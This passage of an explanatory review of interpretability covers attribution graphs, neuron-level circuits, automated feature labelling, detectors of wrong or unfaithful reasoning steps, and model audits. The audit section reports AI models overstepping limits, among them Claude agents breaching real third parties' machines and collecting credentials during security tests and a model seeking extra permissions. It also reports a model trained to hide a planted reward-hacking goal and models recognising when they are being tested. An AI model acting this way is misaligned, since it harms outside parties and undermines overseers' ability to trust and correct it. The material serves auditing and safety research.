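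Nanda and Lindsey list ways to find hypotheses without attribution graphs, including careful prompting, reading many chains of thought at once, and linear probes (simple classifiers that detect a concept in a model's internal vectors). They accept that graphs can lead to more detailed hypotheses, but ask which applications need that much detail. They also propose timing how long researchers take with each tool to get from a strange behaviour to a correct, tested explanation. Without such measurements, the evidence for using graphs consists of examples of what they have revealed.

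### A known circuit as a check

In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien worked out how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. They found MLP neurons that together suppress earlier years and promote later ones, whatever the starting year.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests whether a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) leads to the same account. The researchers trained one with 589,824 features, built a graph for the 1711 sentence, and selected the features that contributed most to the ten most likely outputs. They then ran about 100 versions of the sentence with different starting years and calculated how strongly each feature promoted each possible final year.

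Much of the result matched that of the 2023 study. The graph showed a dense flow from the token "11" to the last position, where the model predicts the year. In ordinary text, several of the strongest features were active just before the larger numbers in a sequence. The researchers found these features without the earlier study's laborious interventions.

The features were less tidy than the neurons. The one that contributed most to the answer "18" promoted years above 12, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even if the war had started in 1790. Other features were extremely narrow. One contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and another only when it was 11. One fairly influential feature favoured small numbers, which is the wrong direction for this task. Another promoted even-numbered years when the starting year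 was odd, and was also active before the second half of phrases such as "pros and cons". Nothing in the 2023 account corresponds to this last feature.

Some of these differences may come from how Goodfire ran the comparison. The 2023 study chose its neurons using many prompts, while Goodfire chose its features using only one. The Goodfire researchers suggest that combining several prompts might remove distracting features and give a cleaner circuit. They also calculated each feature's effect without the features it normally works with. The joint report suggests another reason the features are narrow, which is that training favors narrow features in sparse transcoders.

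The plot over 100 prompts shows that the feature behind "18" mostly promotes large numbers, although "greater than the starting year" would have seemed a sensible label from the 1711 graph and the example texts alone. Someone checking a chain of thought would likewise need to test a feature labelled "divide by 5" on other numbers before using it as evidence that the model performed a division.

### Planning in open models

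Hanna and Ameisen looked for the kind of planning that Anthropic had found in Haiku's poems. They require a model to have an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. It causes the model to write that word or concept, further ahead than the next token. They call this forward planning.
2. It causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. They call this backward planning.

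Being able to read a later word from a model's internal vectors doesn't prove that the model planned it. If a model always writes the same word, a researcher can predict its output perfectly even though it plans nothing.

The simplest task used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model must take account of a word it hasn't yet written. The researchers built graphs for five Qwen3 models.

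| Model size | Choosing "an" | Completing rhyming couplets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Always choose "a" | Often fail to rhyme |
| 4B and 8B | Choose "an" more often as size increases | Results improve with size |
| 14B | Right in over 80% of cases that need "an" | Rhymes about 60% of the time, with no strong sign of backward planning |

The smaller models sometimes compute the later word correctly but don't use it to choose the verb before it. In a similar task about dogs leaving, models below 14B parameters could calculate that one dog remained, but wrote "there are 1 dog".

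In the 14B model's graph for the accountant sentence, features for the planned word "accountant" lead to features for saying "an". Setting the planning features to zero made successful models choose "an" less often. Where models had failed, multiplying these features' activity by five greatly improved their results, even in the 4B and 8B models, while boosting random features did not. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the plan seems to work largely through intermediate steps. These interventions had little effect on sentences that needed "a", the more common article, which a model can get right without planning.

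The poem result replicated only partly. Near the end of the second line, larger Qwen3 models attend to the end of the first line and pick up its rhyming sound. When the researchers suppressed the features for that sound and injected those for another, these models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which met the first condition. To test the second, the researchers took lines written with and without the injection, removed the last word, and had the models complete them while steering towards the new rhyme. The models produced that rhyme about equally often with either line. The injection had changed the words in the middle of the line, but they didn't lead up to the new rhyme the way Haiku's line led up to "rabbit".

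There were hints of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, the 14B model had a feature for "night" before it wrote "in the night". Injecting such features into stories sometimes made models write a whole phrase that suited the word.

The cosine case depends on the second condition, because the suggested 4 has to affect the 0.8 that comes before the final answer. The Qwen3 results suggest that smaller models may often be unable to do this, at least over more than a few words.

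### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B without a transcoder, using the activations of individual MLP neurons before the layer combines them into one output. This gave circuits about 100 times smaller than those based on the combined output. They also adopted a different method for scoring each neuron's importance, which treats the neuron's non-linear function as multiplication by a number recorded from the prompt.

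One test required the model to choose a singular or plural verb, such as "are" after "The parents". The researchers left about 200 neurons unchanged and set all the others to their average activity. The model's preference for the correct verb hardly changed. Earlier work had suggested that only learned features, such as those from sparse autoencoders, could produce circuits this small.

They then repeated the Dallas study on the instruction-tuned version of the model. Their method identified 257 influential neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as the features in Haiku: Dallas, state, Texas, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the activity of just one "say a capital" neuron could make the model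 answer with the state instead of its capital.

The 23 neurons were chosen from 257 by their descriptions, so the researchers' expectations could have influenced the result. Some descriptions also don't match their group well, such as a "say Austin" neuron described as responding to words ending in "un". Changing the "state" group didn't affect the model's top answer. The interventions are better evidence than the grouping, and they make the two-step route one of the best-supported findings in this field, since researchers have now found it with a CLT in Haiku, transcoders in Gemma 2, and ordinary neurons in Llama.

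### The claim that most neurons are already readable

Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, helped establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts because of superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), he argues that the field misread the evidence. He thinks a neuron's meanings are usually related, because it starts with one pattern and develops offshoots of it during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

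Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how much weight weak activations get and what counts as one job.

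In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. The blogger thezvi points out that setting this figure against the later 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. This estimate is for the same model as the 2023 figure, but it may use a different standard.

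Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He considers the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron with a harmless label could still combine with another to contribute to something harmful.

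A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It argues that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. The sparsity test used one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which activates only some of its parts for each token. Keeping just the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in those parts (about 7.8%) increased prediction error by only 2.9%.

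In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold because the larger models have many more neurons. The number matters more than the share to anyone interpreting neurons one by one.

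Other evidence is more favourable to neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John, so an investigator looking for the source of that name could easily have missed the neuron.

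### What this would change for an investigator

Graphs made of neurons would need no transcoder and would have no error nodes from failed reconstruction. Having no error nodes would help most when a calculation seems to be missing, as in the cosine problem without a suggestion. A neuron graph includes every MLP neuron before pruning, so finding no calculation there would be somewhat stronger evidence that the model was guessing.

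If the calculation were missing from a graph, that wouldn't prove the model skipped it, because the calculation might be spread over many neurons that each fall below the threshold for inclusion. Arora and colleagues' method also freezes attention patterns and uses a linear approximation for each prompt, so its graphs need the same tests in the original model.

Reading would probably take longer, because even a short question about Dallas involved 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many for a person to interpret easily. Investigators could save much of that time if Cammarata is right, because they could reuse one set of reliable labels across many prompts. But if Nanda is right, the labels would help them form hypotheses but not rule out a hidden influence. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually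 requires changing many neurons, so inhibiting just one is a weak test.

### Whether anyone has repeated the suggested-answer result

None of these studies reports the suggested-answer experiment on an open model. Goodfire tested a comparison of years, and Arora and colleagues chose state capitals for their main case study. Hanna and Ameisen say that they couldn't study unfaithful chains of thought because Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters struggle with tasks of that complexity. Judging by these studies, the only evidence for the central case is a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The company that built the model did that study, and outsiders can't rerun it.

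Parts of the case have wider support. Behavioural studies of many models have found that hints change answers without appearing in the chain of thought. In Qwen3 14B, a word the model hasn't written yet affects its choice of article before that word. But neither result shows an open model deriving a step in its working from an answer the user supplied.

A replication would need a model that can work out which intermediate value leads to the suggested answer but can't calculate the cosine. Qwen3 14B may be too weak. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS 20B are reasonable candidates because they are larger and have public transcoders. An investigator could first check whether the written cosine changes with the suggestion. If it does, a graph and interventions could show whether the mechanism resembles Haiku's. If it doesn't, that would cast little doubt on the original finding, since the model may ignore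 the suggestion or be unable to work backwards from it.

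## Automating the reading

A person needs hours to read one graph, so researchers have begun to automate parts of the work. Some programs name the features in a graph and sort them into groups. Others score a written step directly, as probably wrong or probably unfaithful. In experiments on short factual prompts, automatic groups do about as well as groups made by people. The scores are harder to trust because they depend on labels that describe the text rather than the computation behind it.

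### Naming features by varying the prompt

A feature's response to a single prompt can be ambiguous. In the graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature is active on "is". It could be a detector for that word, or it could promote whatever the model is about to write. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, settle such cases by running each feature on several related sentences. They use Gemma 2 2B with a cross-layer transcoder, and their program works in six steps:

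1. Build the graph and keep the most influential features, up to 95% of the total influence.
2. Have a language model list the main concepts in the prompt and write four or five probe prompts about them with similar grammar, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin".
3. Measure each feature's activity on each probe, recording where it peaks and how widely it spreads.
4. Assign the feature a role according to fixed thresholds.
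5. Name it after the content word that it responds to or promotes.
6. Merge features with the same role and name into a supernode, leaving out any whose role or name holds on fewer than 60% of the probes.

The program assigns each feature one of four roles. If a feature peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes, the program treats it as a detector for that word. A feature that peaks on several related words represents a broader concept, and one that is active across most of the sentence represents a relationship. A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks on grammatical words such as "is" or "the" is a "say X" feature, and the program searches up to seven tokens away for the content word that it promotes. The ambiguous feature in the Dallas graph peaked on "is", "the" and "as" in different probes, always before a mention of the capital, so the program named it "Say (capital)".

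Fixed rules make the labels easy to audit, since a reader who disagrees with one can look up the threshold that produced it.

The program placed 458 of the Dallas graph's 1,182 features in eight groups. The resulting subgraph had a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.30 for a human-made one with about 20 features. The higher score isn't much of an achievement, because these scores count only grouped features and the program grouped over 20 times as many.

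Swapping features is a better test of the labels. For each pair of states, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the feature groups for one state and boosted those for the other, letting attention patterns change freely. They checked whether the model then named the other state's capital. They did the same for authors, company founders and painters. As controls, they used random features from the same layers and the most influential features regardless of label.

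| Task | Pairs | Best result for each pair | One fixed combination | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 43.6% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company founders | 132 | 41.7% | 34.1% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters' first names | 90 | 18.9% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The "best result" column makes the method look better than it is. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups, searched for a better strength if those failed, and counted a success if anything worked. The next column uses whichever single combination did best on that task, at one strength. The controls also had a search over strengths, so a clear lead in this column is good evidence that the names matter. The labelled groups keep a clear lead on every task except painters.

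Some failures show that a group's label was too broad, which a reader could not have told from the label alone. Boosting the Kansas groups once made the model write "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. An attempt to switch from Windows to Oculus produced "Rift", a product, instead of the founder's name.

The researchers could compare their automatic groups with human ones only for the Dallas example. They tried to make the model answer "Austin" for 49 other states, and succeeded for 40 with the automatic groups and 38 with the human ones. Each attempt with the human groups required boosting only about four features, compared with about 97 for the automatic groups. When the researchers shuffled the human labels among the same features, no attempt succeeded.

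### Asking a language model to group the features

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) replace the fixed rules with a language model's judgement. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the others in batches, and finally merges duplicate groups and drops irrelevant ones. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585.

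The researchers compared the automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs that people had annotated. They gave a language model a summary of one group and ten feature descriptions, and asked it to pick the only one that belonged to the group. It chose correctly 66.6% of the time for human groups and 80.8% for automatic groups made from the 50 most influential features. In a similar test with example texts instead of descriptions, both kinds of group scored about 82%.

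The description test favours the automatic method because that method groups features by how similar their descriptions are. A person may group features that have the same inputs and outputs in the graph but quite different descriptions, and would lose points for it. The automatic method's higher score therefore doesn't show that its groups are closer to the model's mechanism.

A test on 100 two-step questions is more informative. The program found a group of features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two others it missed features that a person could find, and in the last the pruned graph contained no such features. Removing the groups' activity made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made that answer more likely.

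The program did less well on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the structure earlier work had found. Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that it ignores each feature's layer and position, as well as the edges between features. That would be a serious problem in the cosine example, where a group called "4" could mix features from the user's suggestion with features from the 4 in 23,423. ADAG, a related method for neurons, does use the graph's attributions to form its groups.

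Automated annotation also makes it possible to search for cases that nobody had thought to look for. The researchers annotated 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia sentences and had another language model rate how interesting they were. They read the top ten and found two worth reporting. In one, the text described a highway that follows "the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "of the Flathead River". A similar search through chains of thought could look for answers that depend on something missing from the text, but the graphs it found would need the same checks as any other.

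### Correct steps and faithful steps

Even with good labels, someone has to decide whether the graph supports the written step. Researchers have tried to automate that decision too, but detecting that a step is wrong is different from detecting that it misrepresents the model's actual reasoning.

| | The text reports the computation | The text misreports the computation |
|---|---|---|
| The step is right | Giving 0.8 as the square root of 0.64 | Explaining 36 + 59 by carrying a 1 |
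| The step is wrong | Multiplying too early and writing down the product | Writing 0.8 for a cosine after dividing the user's 4 by 5 |

A perfect error detector would flag the bottom row, and a perfect unfaithfulness detector would flag the right-hand column. An error detector might flag the cosine example, but only because the number is wrong. If the user had suggested the right answer, the model could have divided it by 5 and written the right cosine. The reasoning would have been just as unfaithful, but the error detector should not have flagged it.

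### A classifier for wrong steps

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from the structure of their graphs. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with per-layer transcoders and built a graph at the last token of each written step. They pruned each graph and reduced it to a list of measurements, including:

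- the number of active features and the model's certainty about the next token;
- the strength of the features, their influence and their spread across layers;
- the density of connections and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output.

The classifier combines many small decision trees. It sees only these numbers and has no information about what any feature means.

The researchers tested it on true-or-false expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They compared it with ten other methods, five that used the model's output probabilities and five that used its internal vectors. The scores below are AUROC values, the chance that a method ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing would score 50%.

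| Task | Steps | Share wrong | Best other method | Graph classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 126,624 | 0.2% | 58.8% | 75.9% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 155,434 | 1.2% | 76.5% | 92.5% |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 62.6% | 70.2% |

A larger Llama model labelled the steps as right or wrong. For the two sets of expressions, a program also checked whether the expression still had the right value after each step, and the researchers kept a label only when the model and the program agreed. They discarded all steps after the first mistake, because a later step can be correct arithmetic on the wrong expression. When they labelled about 700 steps themselves, they agreed with the larger model on 84.1% and with one another on 87.3%.

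Most of the steps the classifier flags would be correct, despite the impressive arithmetic result, because errors are so rare. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it has to flag 37.1% of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps with 120 errors, it would catch 114 errors and also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong.

The classifier also transfers poorly between tasks. After training on arithmetic expressions, it scored 57.0% on GSM8K, lower than the best other method. After training on true-or-false expressions, it scored 44.4%, worse than guessing. A version trained on all three tasks did almost as well as the specialised versions on arithmetic and slightly better on GSM8K. So one classifier can learn several kinds of error, but it needs labelled examples of each.

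Zhao and colleagues also used the classifier to find and correct two mistakes. In the first, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98 instead of first adding the other 7. The classifier flagged this step, partly because a late feature associated with multiplication was unusually active. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. In the second, boosting a multiplication feature corrected a mistake with a minus sign.

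These examples suggest that particular features contributed to the errors, but two successes don't show how often this would work. The researchers ran their analysis on the replacement model, so the original might respond differently. The first example also shows that an error can occur without unfaithful reasoning, since the model seems to have multiplied too early and that step appears openly in its text.

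### Whether the classifier has learned difficulty

Hard steps go wrong more often than easy ones, so a classifier could score well just by recognising hard steps. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing arithmetic problems with the same number of operators. The classifier kept its lead with five, seven and ten operators, so it isn't just counting them. But steps within such problems still vary a lot in difficulty. For example, adding 5 and 9 is easier than multiplying −9 by 54.

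Another of their experiments suggests that difficulty may matter a great deal. They instead trained the classifier on the graph built at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step in question.

| Task | Graph before the step | Graph after the step |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 68.7% | 75.9% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| GSM8K | 70.3% | 70.2% |

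The earlier graph gives about 85% of the improvement over guessing on arithmetic and all of it on GSM8K. We would expect this if the classifier recognised situations in which the model tends to fail. We would also expect it if the model had already started to go wrong before writing the step, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The later graph adds information on the two sets of expressions. However, a graph built at the last token of a step explains the next token, not the number inside the step. Some of the added information may therefore reflect the model's reaction to a mistake it has already written.

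A simple baseline would help to separate these explanations. It would use only surface facts about each step, such as the operation, the size of the numbers, the length of the text and the position in the solution. None of the ten comparison methods is limited to such facts. If this baseline came close to 92.5% on arithmetic, the graphs would add little.

### A detector trained on labels of unfaithfulness

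*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* tries to detect unfaithfulness itself by comparing each sentence with the circuit behind it. It uses the same Llama model and the transcoders that Zhao and colleagues released.

Tracing every token would take too much memory, so the program first selects a few from each sentence. It drops tokens the model was very certain about. It then replaces each remaining candidate with an alternative, lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the meaning and the model's later predictions change. The program builds the sentence's circuit from the tokens with the largest effects. Compared with the earlier classifier, this reduced the number of traced tokens by 62 to 69% and peak memory by about half.

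The program then produces two vectors for each sentence. A neural network computes the first from the circuit, and the second is the average of the model's 15th-layer internal vectors over the sentence's tokens. The program links the sentences into two networks, one for each set of vectors, and calculates a distance s between the networks. This distance depends on how well individual sentences match and on whether the sentences relate to each other in the same way. If s exceeds a threshold, the program labels the chain of thought unfaithful.

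The labels come from FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of chains of thought that people annotated according to set criteria. The annotators looked mainly for post-hoc reasoning, which justifies an answer fixed in advance, and for spurious chains, whose steps look coherent but don't properly connect the question to the answer. The criteria rely on observable signs of unfaithfulness, so a label of "faithful" means only that the annotators found none. They would probably have labeled the model's account of 36 + 59 faithful, because every line is correct and leads to the answer.

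The detector also learns from these labels. For each chain of thought, training minimises

loss = s, if the label is "faithful"

loss = max(0, m − s), if the label is "unfaithful"

where m is the smallest distance that an unfaithful example should have. Training therefore adjusts both sets of vectors until the distances fit the labels. A large s means that the example resembles those that people called unfaithful, which is weaker than an independent measurement of a mismatch between text and computation.

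The study compares the detector with 11 others. Some edit the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes, some track the answer's probability as the text grows, and one uses a language model to judge the reasoning against a list of criteria. The table gives accuracy and F1, a score that is high only if a detector finds most unfaithful examples and raises few false alarms.

| Questions | Accuracy | Best other accuracy | F1 | Best other F1 |
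|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (LogicQA) | 69.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 78.0% | 68.0% | 71.5% | 67.3% |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 77.0% | 73.7% | 72.8% | 70.3% |
| Biomedicine (HLE-Bio) | 78.0% | 70.2% | 79.7% | 76.2% |

The gains in F1 are modest, at 1.4 to 4.2 points. The detector is trained on the benchmark's labels, while the language-model judge and the editing tests are not, so part of the detector's lead may come from learning how these annotators label. A classifier of Zhao and colleagues' design, applied to the same labels, reached 68.0% accuracy on TruthfulQA and 63.0% on AQuA, but ran out of memory on the other two datasets.

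It's unclear how much the circuits contribute. Removing the network that encodes them reduced accuracy by about 10 points on average. But the vectors used to represent the text also come from inside the model, and carry information about topic, wording and style. The study's ablations don't include a classifier trained on those vectors alone. If one did almost as well, the detector could be recognising the style of post-hoc reasoning without learning anything about its causes.

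The results on new subjects are mixed. A detector trained on the biomedical questions had a slightly higher F1 score on LogicQA than one trained on LogicQA itself, which suggests that it learned more than the vocabulary of one subject. Transfer to or from algebra was much worse, with most F1 scores below half of what training on the target subject achieved. The cosine example is mathematical, so an investigator checking similar cases would need labelled mathematical examples.

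### What a person can check behind a score

An investigator can test a label such as "Texas" by reading the example texts or swapping the features, but has no comparable way to test a score of 0.8 for a sentence. One way to work back from the score, as in the arithmetic example, is to find the measurement that contributed most, then the features behind that measurement, then what those features do. This worked in the example because a person could recognise a feature for multiplication and predict what would happen without it. If the score depended mainly on graph density, there might be no single feature to test.

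The discrepancy detector's distance has one part for the content of sentences and another for the relations between them. Post-hoc reasoning correlated more with the content part (0.58, against 0.22 for relations), and spurious chains more with the relations part (0.61, against 0.24 for content). The detector can also display which sentences failed to match. An investigator can use this information to decide where to look, but it doesn't identify the cause, such as a user's suggestion.

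For now, such scores are most useful for deciding which steps to read first. This saves only a modest amount of time, because the classifier flags about 38% of all steps at the setting that catches 95% of arithmetic errors. Investigators also need to read a random sample of the unflagged steps to estimate how many problems the classifier missed.

To find out whether a detector responds to more than wording and difficulty, an investigator could keep both the same. In the cosine problem, the investigator would copy the working that the model wrote after the user suggested 4, word for word, into a prompt without the suggestion. If the detector gives both versions nearly the same score, it isn't responding to the source of the 0.8. A higher score with the suggestion would be encouraging, but the detector might just react to any suggestion. Repeating the comparison with the square root of 0.64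 would help check this, because the suggestion should make little difference to the score there.

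## Graphs in model audits, and when another test is better

Auditors usually want to know more than whether one chain of thought is faithful. They may suspect that a model has a goal its developers haven't noticed, or need to explain why it did something harmful. Attribution graphs have helped with a question like this in one experiment, where the investigators already knew the answer. In real investigations, auditors can also choose tests that need fewer resources than graphs, and some of those have improved a lot since 2025.

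### A model with a planted goal

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Training favours high-scoring answers, so flaws in the scoring can give the language model odd habits. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had deliberately trained to cater to biases in reward models. The researchers had invented these biases, which included higher scores for recipes with chocolate and for poems with a "meta" verse that comments on the poem itself. The model had also learned not to admit to this goal, so an auditor couldn't discover it just by asking.

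The investigators found features that represent biases in reward models and were active in all 100 dialogue prompts they checked. This suggests that training had tied the biases to the model's role as an assistant. But because the features are active in every dialogue, an auditor can't tell from their activity alone which answers they affected. To find out, the auditor needs an intervention or a graph, which estimates how much the features contributed to one particular word.

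When the investigators suppressed the bias features, the share of poems with an added meta verse fell from about 48% to about 12%, so the features were a major cause of the added verses. The remaining 12% could have some other cause, or the suppression may have been incomplete.

The bias features explained less of the chocolate example. They contributed to the model's choice of chocolate, but most of the effect came through other pathways. For instance, training might have taught the model to add chocolate directly, without any step involving reward models. An auditor who found the bias features in this graph and stopped there would have overestimated the hidden goal's role.

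The investigators knew the goal before they started, so they knew to look for features about reward models. Their study shows that graphs and interventions can confirm a suspected goal and estimate its effect on an answer, but it doesn't test whether an auditor could discover the goal this way. To test that, researchers could give the modified model to some teams and ordinary Haiku to others, tell every team only that something may be wrong, and count how many find the goal and how many report one that isn't there.

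### System cards and incident investigations

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic says it "experimented with" three interpretability methods as practical tools in its alignment assessment: attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors. The assessment covered reward hacking, sabotage and whether the model recognises that it is taking a test. The inclusion of attribution graphs doesn't mean that a model has to pass a graph-based test before release.

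Anthropic has also investigated four cases in which Claude models harmed real organisations by gaining access to their systems during security tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. To look for further cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

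Nobody could do a search of this size with graphs. Reading one graph for each flagged transcript, at three hours per graph, would take 27.6 million hours, or nearly 14,000 working years. Auditors could use graphs only afterwards, to help explain the few cases a search had found.

SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that in one of the four incidents, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its target by giving it a duplicate network address. After trying eight times to leave the task and failing, it found a third party's machine, got in with a password it discovered there, and collected more credentials.

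The investigators wanted to know whether the model had treated this machine as part of the exercise. The model considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its reasoning blocks. When Anthropic questioned the model later, in 79% of its answers it called the machine a target built for the exercise. In the other 21%, it described a real machine that was still part of the exercise.

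Both findings rely on the model's own text. The later answers have the same weakness as Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59, since a model can give a plausible explanation of its behaviour without access to the cause. The reasoning blocks are better evidence because the model wrote them during the attack, though they could still leave something out. The eight attempts to leave are actions, and they are consistent with the model not looking for a real victim.

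A graph could in principle test the account further. An investigator would choose the token where the model committed to attacking the machine, then look for features that represent an exercise or a real third party. But the model makes many such choices in a long run, and the decisive one may come well before the first harmful command.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute security test that deliberately included internet access. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic examined one of those nine transcripts in depth and also looked at the other eight.

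Any proposed cause also has to explain why the model stayed within bounds in the other 34 runs, and a graph of one bad action can't show that. An investigator could resample a bad run from successive points to find the message after which it usually goes wrong, then build a graph there.

### Changing the prompt first

In the cosine problem, the easiest test is to vary the user's suggested answer. It requires only sending prompts and reading replies, and it is the only test here that an outsider can run on a closed model.

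It can show more about the route to an answer than a single comparison would suggest. If the model divides the suggestion by 5, its written cosine should follow a straight line:

written cosine = suggested answer / 5

Suggestions of 2, 3, 4 and 4.5 should then produce 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. If the model's replies followed this pattern, they would be very hard to explain unless the model was internally doing something equivalent to division. The investigator would have learned this from the replies alone, without knowing anything about the model's features.

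A graph adds detail about how the model divides, such as whether it has a general feature for dividing by 5 or has memorised that 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. This difference doesn't matter to a user who wants to know whether the model has checked their answer.

The test's precision is also easy to estimate, whereas few results from graphs come with a margin of error. Suppose a hint raises the share of answers that choose option C from 20% to 40%, with 100 replies in each condition. The standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

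However, the investigator needs a suspected cause to vary, and in an ordinary conversation that could be the user's tone, an example from earlier in the text, or something the model learned in training.

### Probes and steering

A linear probe detects a concept in a model's internal vectors. The investigator collects texts that involve the concept and similar texts that don't, runs the model on both sets, and averages the vectors at some layer. The difference between the averages gives a direction v, and the probe's score for a new vector x is the dot product of the two:

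v = average of x with the concept − average of x without it

score = v · x

Training a probe requires access to the internal vectors and a set of labelled texts, but no transcoder. Once the probe's direction is known, scoring a vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8,000 operations, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion for each token. A developer can therefore run many probes on every token a model writes.

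Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's guide to interpretability methods, describes how Anthropic used a probe on Claude Mythos Preview to detect whether the model recognised it was being tested. The probe found signs of this in 8 to 17% of cases, depending on the test. The guide explains that such a figure is uncertain because a probe detects only the version of a concept that its examples cover, and a model may represent a broad concept such as honesty in several directions. If developers train the model against the probe's score, the concept may move to another direction.

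The main drawback of using a probe to check written reasoning is that it shows what information is present, not whether the model used it. A probe for the user's suggestion would probably respond in the square-root problem too, where Haiku calculated the answer itself, because the model has read the suggestion in both cases.

Steering tests whether a concept makes a difference. The investigator adds a multiple of its direction to the model's vectors, or subtracts one:

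x ← x + αv

The strength α can be positive or negative, and the investigator compares the replies at several strengths. Interventions on graphs work in much the same way, but steering needs only a direction, which the investigator can get from a few contrasting prompts. Steering takes less work when someone already suspects that a particular concept affects the answer and wants to check.

Anthropic steered Mythos Preview away from recognising that it was being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Astral Codex Ten objects that we can't tell how much of the recognition the steering removed. If it removed only a little, removing all of it could increase misbehaviour much more.

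In another experiment on the same model, the researchers looked at runs in which it had tried to gain extra permissions on the computer it was using. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active at the time. Surprisingly, the model became more aggressive when the researchers suppressed these features. The features had apparently been restraining it by helping it recognise that an action was too risky.

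An auditor with only a probe might have wrongly concluded that these features were driving the behaviour. A graph has signed edges, so it could have shown the features' negative effect on the risky action before anyone tried to suppress them. But steering also revealed the mistake, and it required much less reading than a graph would have.

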